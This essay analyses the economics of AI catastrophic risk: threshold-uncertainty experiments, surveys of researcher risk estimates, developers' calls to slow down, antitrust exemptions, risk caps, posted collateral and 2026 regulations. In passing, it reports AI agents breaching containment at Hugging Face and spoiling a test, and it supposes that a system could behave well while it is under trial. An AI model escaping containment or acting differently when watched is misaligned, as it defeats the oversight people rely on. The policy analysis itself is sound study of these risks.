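Huynh and colleagues gave a version of this game to five language models, in groups of six copies of the same model. Four models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money. Several correctly identified which strategy paid more at each risk level but kept contributing the same amount. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a shared danger restrains them. It was also fragile, because when different models played together, one that stopped giving in the last round could make the whole group fail.

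### When nobody knows where the disaster begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would keep them safe, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can no longer correct it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much it matters when the threshold is unknown.

In their game, ten players buy chips towards a joint total. Each can buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the total falls short of a threshold, each player loses €15. When players know the threshold is 150, they can reach it by each buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. This costs each player €6, much less than the €15 loss.

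Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect when the threshold was known.

Suppose a group has bought 149 chips and the threshold is known to be 150. The next chip saves its buyer €15, so it is worth buying for €1. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the next chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays her €0.05, so she gets back €0.20 for her €1. The group as a whole gets €2, so the purchase benefits the group but loses the buyer money.

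A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a limit to how much uncertainty groups can overcome. With these payoffs, contributing a €1 chip is no longer worth the cost once the range of uncertainty is more than about 16 chips wide. The success rates come from ten groups in each condition.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Value to the whole group | Groups that avoided disaster |
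|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the total | €150.50 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0% |

Groups stop succeeding at the point the calculation predicts. When players know the threshold, they face a problem of trust that they can often solve by talking, but an unknown threshold leaves them with an ordinary externality, even though the disaster would hit all of them. In the last row, the buyer of a chip creates €1.80 of benefit for the other nine players and receives none of it. A Pigouvian subsidy of €1.80 per chip would make her buy it. Gan's labs have the same problem when they decide whether to slow down. The groups in the experiment failed even without a contest effect, since there was no prize for being first.

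The experiment relaxes assumption 5 only slightly, because the players still knew the range and the odds within it, whereas AI developers don't know either and disagree about them.

Better information might help if it were precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a game like Milinski's in groups of six. Some groups knew the target was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. If the target had been $120 for every group, 90% of the informed groups and 30% of the uninformed ones would have avoided disaster.

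Halfway through, some uninformed groups received a warning that narrowed the range. A range of $84 to $156 did not restore cooperation. A range of $108 to $132 increased contributions and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that early failures to cooperate may be hard to make up for in the time left. Compared with these warnings, the Hugging Face breach was very imprecise, because it didn't show how much more capable the agents would have to be before OpenAI could no longer switch them off.

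## What developers, researchers and the public say about the risk, and what developers do

The players in these experiments saw their odds on a screen, whereas AI developers have to judge the danger for themselves. A developer that takes a large risk may not know how large it is, which is the knowledge problem Barnett described. It may know but go ahead because most of the harm would fall on other people. Or it may want to slow down but fear that a rival won't. Each explanation predicts different statements and behaviour from developers.

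| Why the developer takes the risk | What it says about the danger | How it responds to a proposed limit on every competitor | What would make it slow down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know the risk | It is small | Sees no need for one | Evidence of danger |
| It knows, and the cost falls on others | As little as possible | Opposes it, or wants a weak one | Having to pay for the risk |
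| It knows, and fears rivals | It is serious | Asks for one | Confidence that rivals will follow |

Without a limit, neither a developer that ignores other people's losses nor one that fears its rivals will slow down, but the two respond differently to a limit that applies to all developers. Suppose there are three developers, and slowing down costs each of them 1 in delayed profits. A developer that slows alone also loses 10 in customers. Its owners value the reduction in danger to themselves at 1 if only their company slows and at 3 if all three do. They won't slow alone, because that costs them 11 and brings them 1, but they will welcome a rule that costs them 1 and brings them 3. If they valued the full reduction at only 0.5, they would oppose the rule too, even if it were worth 1,000 to everyone else.

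A developer that asks for a rule may still impose an externality, because it will want the rule to stop at the point where further delay hurts the developer more than it protects it. Gan's three labs, for instance, would together accept a 6% chance of catastrophe.

### What AI researchers estimate

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). They could hold that view because they worry about lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction. The best-documented estimates of extinction risk are older and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports an October 2023 survey of researchers with papers at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts, which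 ran the survey, invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people responded (15%).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts a survey question that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Other wordings of the question produced medians of up to 10%.

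Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey. He objected that many questions were written from the point of view of people who already believe in the threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates the field's concern. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this kind of bias, but with a 15% response rate it could still be substantial.

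Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, using the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* More named the control or alignment of future systems. AI Impacts, which ran a competing survey, puts the London survey's response rate at 4% in the *FAQ* on its own survey.

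The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Together, the results suggest that most AI researchers have heard the argument and give it some weight, but don't think about it much.

Estimates of the risk vary widely with how the question is asked and who answers it. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50% before the event began.

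### What people inside the companies say

AI developers know about the danger, and their leaders have warned about it publicly. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the reduction of that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects other statements. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

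Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He added that many executives soften their language for the press.

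Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

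Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a much higher figure, 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that condition, which makes the estimate partly a forecast about politics.

Risks of this size might not deter a developer even if it had no rivals. By the earlier formula, someone who expects a 10% chance of death gains from going ahead if success would make life at least 11% better. At a 25% chance of death, success would have to make life at least a third better. People who expect AI to cure most diseases may well hope for more than that. The leaders' stated estimates are therefore compatible with an ordinary externality, in which the gamble looks worthwhile to them but not to many of the people who share the danger.

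There is good reason to discount what insiders say, because a warning that a product might overpower humanity also advertises how capable the product is. Coxon gave up his job to make his statement, so it is harder to dismiss on those grounds, but he chose which private conversations to describe.

Resignations can also shift the average risk estimate among the remaining employees, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five employees put the risk at 30% and five put it at 2%, for an average of 16%. If three of the more worried employees leave, the average falls to 10%. Selection can raise the average in safety teams, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on preventing it.

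### Asking for a common limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone at once. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, said the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters in the race models because each competitor's restraint depends on what it expects the others to do.

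Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that, after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said AI development should slow down. Their proposals depend on other companies joining in and, to some extent, on regulation, as one would expect from developers that fear their rivals. But Huamani and Chan note that any leading company could in theory slow down whenever it liked.

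OpenAI showed limited restraint when it paused some training after the breach of Hugging Face. It also said it would hold off on selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. So rivalry does not rule out all restraint by one company. But OpenAI's agents had also caused an outage inside the company and spoiled the test it was running, so the pause is weak evidence that it would stop to protect other people. By November, AI companies were starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that many of the people involved were voicing concern about it at the time.

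### The request for an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. In September 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A developer would have no safety reason to ask for this if it thought the risk was small, or if it was content to race and let other people bear the danger. The request is the clearest sign that fear of rivals is part of why developers don't slow down on their own.

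But a cartel would make the same request. If every leading company delays its next model, each saves the cost of racing and can keep charging for its current one, whether or not AI is dangerous. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that makes roughly this complaint. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

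When AI companies ask for regulation, the terms they accept would be better evidence of their motives than the request itself. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe would likely accept outside inspectors and limits that fall hardest on the largest developers, including itself. If it mainly wants protection from competition, it would likely prefer to write the terms privately and impose fixed costs on newcomers. Many companies probably have both motives.

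It is also unclear how much safety cooperation the law prevents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already permits genuine safety cooperation. Slow official guidance is a practical obstacle, according to commentary in Just Security, because it often takes months and companies may need an answer urgently.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrower antitrust exemption that was under discussion before the companies' request, a July bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats. This would help companies that don't know the risk, but companies that know it and fear one another need an agreement on how fast to develop AI, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to stop.

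### What the public would accept

If the risk from AI is an externality, outsiders bear most of the danger and should want developers to take less risk than they do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

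People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. Spending 1% of GDP on safety, Jones's minimum, would come to more than $900 a year for each American, and people might answer differently if the question included that price. How people rank their priorities is more informative, because it suggests that many would give up some advantage over China for more control.

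A survey of 111 national security experts came closer to measuring a trade-off by having them compare the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe with the highest probability they would accept while still pushing for American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the probability was already at or above that limit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The experts are not a sample of the public, and the survey closed before the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The institute ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

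Public concern doesn't show which explanation is right, because the leaders of AI developers also say AI development should slow down. If they mean it, they disagree with the public mainly about how much to slow down and who should pay for it.

### If the risk is negligible

Some experts see almost no risk that would justify slowing down. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the listed estimates of the probability of disaster range from below 0.01%, by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. This spread exaggerates their disagreement, because the people listed don't all define disaster the same way and make different assumptions about how AI will develop, but different definitions can hardly explain a gap this large.

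LeCun and Hubinger could care equally about every person alive and still disagree about whether to continue, because they disagree about facts, such as whether capable systems will resist correction and whether people will get a second chance if they do. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a risk of 0.28%. If LeCun is right, going ahead sacrifices no one and a rule that slows a developer down mostly delays the benefits, but if Hubinger is right, going ahead is reckless.

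To dismiss the danger, a sceptic has to be very confident that the chance of AI killing everyone is far below 0.01%. By the earlier calculation, even a 0.01% chance would justify a tax of $8 trillion.

A single developer who confidently doubts the danger can also keep worried developers racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race to disaster when each thinks there is a high enough chance that the other will never stop. Governments face the same difficulty. The US Treasury answered calls for a pause by saying "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). China called the American proposals a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Each response gives the other country a reason to expect a race, whatever either government believes about the danger.

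## Rules that act before harm occurs: permission, limits and posted collateral

Damages do little to deter a developer that thinks the danger is tiny, and a tax requires the government to quantify the danger. A government can instead require precautions, or forbid an activity until the developer shows it is safe enough, and such rules apply whatever the developer believes.

### Four grounds for choosing regulation

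Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares lawsuits with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they will be sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when injurers understand their risks better than officials do. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors work all year. Regulation has the advantage when injurers can't pay or victims are unlikely to sue.

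For a permanent loss of control, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit both strongly favour regulation, because the damages a developer can expect to pay are close to zero. The low running cost of courts doesn't matter if no court will ever hear the case. Only knowledge favours liability, and it does so weakly, because developers know their own systems better than officials do but don't know this risk well either. Chen et al. reach a similar result for AI products. In their model, a well-designed liability rule handles ordinary accidents, but rules that directly limit extreme risks can work better for large-scale harm.

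Officials' ignorance still matters because when they can't tell which developers are riskier, they impose the same rule on all of them. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

| Safeguards | Cost | Expected harm, safer developer | Expected harm, riskier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
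| None | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Basic | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| Thorough | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The best plan is basic safeguards for the safer developer and thorough ones for the riskier developer, at a total cost of 6 + 14 = 20, counting both safeguards and harm. With regulation alone, officials do best by requiring thorough safeguards from both, which costs 22. With liability alone, if courts collect 30% of the harm on average, the riskier developer chooses thorough safeguards but the safer one chooses none, and the total is again 22. Requiring basic safeguards from both and keeping liability brings the total down to 20, because liability still gives the riskier developer a reason to choose thorough safeguards.

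If courts can collect nothing, developers facing only liability adopt no safeguards, and the total is 48. The uniform rule is then the best available option, with a total of 22, even though it makes the safer developer spend too much.

### A tax or a limit

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes with quantity limits. If officials misjudge how much firms value an activity, a tax leads to the wrong amount of it, while a limit produces the intended amount but may cost the firms too much. Which mistake is worse depends on how steeply the harm rises as the activity increases.

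Suppose a developer is deciding how many large training runs to carry out. Officials think the first run is worth 19 to the developer, the second 18, and so on down to 10 for the tenth. They want ten runs, so they set a tax of 10 per run. In fact each run is worth 6 more than they thought, so the developer carries out 16.

If every run does 10 of harm, this is the right outcome, because each extra run is worth at least the harm it does. A limit of ten runs would have given up a net gain of 15. But if the first ten runs are harmless and the eleventh causes a disaster that does 1,000 of harm, the tax has allowed that disaster in return for six extra runs worth 75 in total, whereas the limit would have prevented it.

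Now suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and the disaster is equally likely to come with any run from the eleventh to the twentieth. The six extra runs made under the tax carry a 60% chance of disaster, an expected loss of 600. The limit of ten is still best, because the eleventh run is worth 15 but carries an expected loss of 100. The same limit would be best for any disaster costing more than 150, so officials don't need to know whether the cost is 1,000 or a million. That is a large advantage when estimates of the right tax range from $800 million to $8 trillion. Officials could get the same result by charging nothing for the first ten runs and a prohibitive amount for the next, but that charge would work as a limit, because nobody would pay it.

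Limiting the runs to ten also gives up nine harmless runs, worth 99 in total, if the danger really starts at the twentieth. And officials have to know that the first ten are safe. If the disaster could come with any of the twenty runs, even the first carries an expected loss of 50 and is worth only 25, so the same reasoning leads to a ban.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), summarising Weitzman in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain that limits also work better when a small change in price would cause a large change in behaviour. If every run is worth 12 to the developer, a tax of 11 per run stops none of them and a tax of 13 stops them all.

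### Waiting for news

A government may also want to delay a technology to learn whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to the new technology's capabilities.

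A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain this year exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. In the main example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that 20%, which by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors with the least potential for damage switch first, and full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%.

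If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The formula implies that after 40 years, about 78% of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology, but only 30% should be using the faster-growing one. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie further in the future.

The model also shows that the right tax can be very sensitive to the growth forecast. If a disaster would cost outsiders as much each year as a sector produces, the tax that makes the sector switch at the right time starts at 36% of its output if growth will be 2.6%. If growth will be 3.8%, the tax starts at 250%, about seven times as much.

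A single tax rate for every sector also can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which might therefore adopt early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors with low potential damage choose freely whether to adopt AI, while barring the others until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the damage.

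But in this model, people learn about the disaster at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting is a safe way to learn. Yet people may not find out whether they can control a far more capable AI system until somebody builds one. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that when people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. This is a good argument for using today's weaker systems widely, but a poor one for deploying a system that people might be unable to withdraw.

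### Approval after a trial

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose an AI system is worth 10 to its users and does either 5 or 25 of harm to outsiders. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects 15 of harm. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance of the lower figure, so it expects 7. If the state charges the developer for harm after it occurs, the developer expects to pay 7, so it releases the system and sells it for 10, although society expects a net loss of 5.

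A small trial could reveal the true harm. The state would then allow the release if the harm was 5 and forbid it if the harm was 25. The expected gain would be 2.5, ignoring the harm done during the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend this policy, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to choose between full release and withdrawal.

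A tax set in advance could in principle work as well, but it would have to correct for the developer's optimism about both the harm and the results of the trial. The regulator can't observe that optimism, and if it charges optimists more, every developer has a reason to pose as a pessimist. Approval avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The main recommendation no longer includes liability because optimistic developers underestimate what they will owe.

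The case for approval depends on the state being right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, so if the developer's optimism is justified, some of the delays and refusals are mistakes. A trial is also useful only if people can withdraw the system afterwards. If they can't, the model reduces to a single decision about whether to release the system at all. With a dangerous enough system, the trial itself could cause a disaster if containment failed, as it did before the breach of Hugging Face. A system that recognises it is being tried out could also behave well until the trial ends.

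### Assessors and a cap on risk

Requiring approval for each release also leaves out what a developer does with systems it never releases. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes several kinds of limits on AI companies, and its preferred one covers everything a company does with its models. The proposal relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

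Under this regime, the government appoints several independent assessors and gives each the same access to an AI company as an employee. Each estimates the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period. The government takes a weighted average of their estimates and requires the company to keep that average below a cap, for example 1% a month.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan's race model also uses, the regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, 40% is roughly a 1% risk per company per month. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk of an accident that could kill everyone is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

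Unlike a limit on chips, a cap on risk rewards any precaution that works. A company could stay below the cap by choosing a less efficient but safer design, paying for closer monitoring, or shutting down a model it had caught misbehaving. A company that can show its next model is safe would not have to slow down.

The weak point of a cap on near-term risk is the risk estimate, because a single assessor can decide whether a company passes. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, the average is 1.7% and the company fails. If the third assessor is replaced by one who says 0.5%, the average is 0.2% and the company passes easily. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low figures and admits that nobody could prove an assessor was biased. It also warns that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company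 it disliked, and that the cap may do little to encourage long-term safety research.

### What a risk ceiling can promise

A government that caps risk will usually also want to cap delay, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake its companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government can guarantee both limits only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

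Gan bases a scenario on the AI Futures Project's example. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about 12 more to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if all computing power goes to safety, or about 17 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

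Gan then looks for a policy that does keep them. The company spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose all AI services for 30 months, or 13% of the services' value over five years. If the government can rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial safety research is enough. Customers then lose only 4.1% of the value, and the chance of catastrophe is again 8%.

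A version of Weitzman's comparison applies here. A risk ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay vary, so if safety research is half as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12. A rule that dictates how companies divide their computing power fixes the dates and lets the danger vary. If safety research achieves nothing, such a rule can raise the chance of catastrophe, in one case by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models without learning anything.

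A monthly ceiling also allows risk to accumulate. If a company and its two competitors stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77%. The simulated risks are much lower because the danger stays far below the ceiling for most of the period, but a cap on total risk would give a firmer guarantee. All these results assume that assessors can measure the danger and that safety lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of the safety knowledge is lost as models improve, the 12-month plan fails even at the assumed productivity.

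### Posted collateral

A cap needs a penalty, but a fine may not deter a company that expects to be bankrupt or enormously powerful. Tan proposes posted collateral, which is money a developer deposits with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeits if it breaks a stated condition.

Tan gives two versions of the condition for forfeiting the deposit. In his text, a country loses it by deploying AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equation, the country loses it only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned.

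The earlier example of Tan's race illustrates the difference. The investment cost was 1, and there was a 0.2 chance of a catastrophe that would cost each country 100. The preemption threshold was 1.25 and the planner's was 51.25. To close that gap, the deposit has to add 40 to the expected cost of going first. This 40 equals the two countries' combined expected loss, 0.2 × 200.

- If the country forfeits the deposit for deploying without certification, it loses the money for certain. A deposit of 40 is enough, because (1 + 40)/0.8 = 51.25.
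- If it forfeits the deposit only after misalignment, it loses the money one time in five. The deposit has to be 200, because (1 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 = 51.25. This is Tan's "double liability rule", under which the deposit is twice the harm to each country.

The deposit of 40 enforces a permission rule rather than putting a price on risk. A country that gets its certificate recovers the money however dangerous its AGI really is, and its threshold for deploying falls back to 1.25. The deposit only makes it expensive to ignore the certifier, so the certifier's standard has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

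A deposit with that purpose should depend on what a country gains by breaking the rule, not on the harm. If safe AGI is worth 1,000, a country gains 0.8 × 1,000 − 1 = 799 more by deploying first than by following. It would forfeit a deposit of 40 to skip the certificate, so the deposit has to be more than 799 to make the rule binding. Tan recognises that a country might treat the lost deposit as a fair price for dominance, which is partly why he also wants rivals to share the prize.

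The deposit of 200 works more like a Pigouvian charge, because its expected cost is higher for a country with a riskier system. But it cannot deter anyone from risking extinction, since a developer that expects to be dead has nothing more to lose by forfeiting money. Tan accepts this, so he has the developer forfeit the deposit before any catastrophe. He also admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and sees deposits as most useful for severe but survivable failures. Even then, careful developers also bear the cost of locking up money, and rich companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

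### The rules in place in December 2026

The United States comes closest to a permission rule in practice, though not formally. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore know that the government can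 stop a release, but not what level of safety would satisfy it.

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The audits may reduce some risks, but a company that fails one loses only its reputation.

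State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The last duty matters because OpenAI's breach began inside the company. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the strictest duties begin. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

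New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced this ban with weaker duties, close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines will reach $3 million for repeated violations. The amended act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

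The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses loss of control most directly. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists it among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Developers that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not proceed if a model exceeds that level. This resembles a safety-case regime, except that each developer sets its own limit. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the same models. From August 2026, the Act empowers the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market.

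None of these measures requires a deposit or sets a common numerical cap on the risk of losing control, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes.

### Ignorance, capture and delay

Regulators share the developers' knowledge problem. An official who doesn't know where the danger begins may set a limit too high to prevent a disaster or so low that it blocks harmless work. But regulators can learn more before harm occurs, for instance by inspecting companies and comparing their results, while a court has to wait for a lawsuit. This work takes money, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that works on AI standards, more than eight times the $10 million that Congress allowed it for 2026. Even $84 million would buy a regulator far less computing power than the companies it inspects have.

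Regulatory capture is harder to fix, because the companies have the most expertise and the most to gain from friendly rules, and a regulator that can stop a release can also favour one company over another. Simple rules are less vulnerable to capture. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power applies to every company equally, and that bribery is easier to catch when inspectors only have to check how a company uses its chips. A safety-case regime assesses safety more directly than a computing limit does, but it leaves more room for favouritism. Publishing the assessors' reasons would help, though some would reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model.

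Delay also causes harm. Even the prospect of tighter rules can slow innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after it seemed that product liability might be extended. That example involves lawsuits, so relying on liability instead of regulation doesn't avoid the problem. Tan argues that the losses from delay are recoverable while those from global ruin are not. This is true of lost income, but not of the lives of people who die waiting for a cure.

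About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more people die. A 0.075% chance of killing all 8 billion people causes the same number of deaths in expectation, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, delay can't lower it that much, and even removing the risk entirely would save fewer than 800,000 lives in expectation. If Hubinger is right that the risk is above 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it removes only a hundredth of it. Both calculations assume that the rule actually delays the danger, but a rule that binds one developer while its rivals carry on may delay it very little.

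## Rules that bind competitors together: pace limits, prize sharing and international agreements

Suppose two AI developers compete for a prize worth 90, each with an even chance of winning. Either can rush, which does 10 of harm to outsiders. A developer that rushes alone raises its chance to 70%, and if both rush, the odds are even again. Rushing therefore adds 20 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning whatever its rival does, a gain worth 0.2 × 90 = 18.

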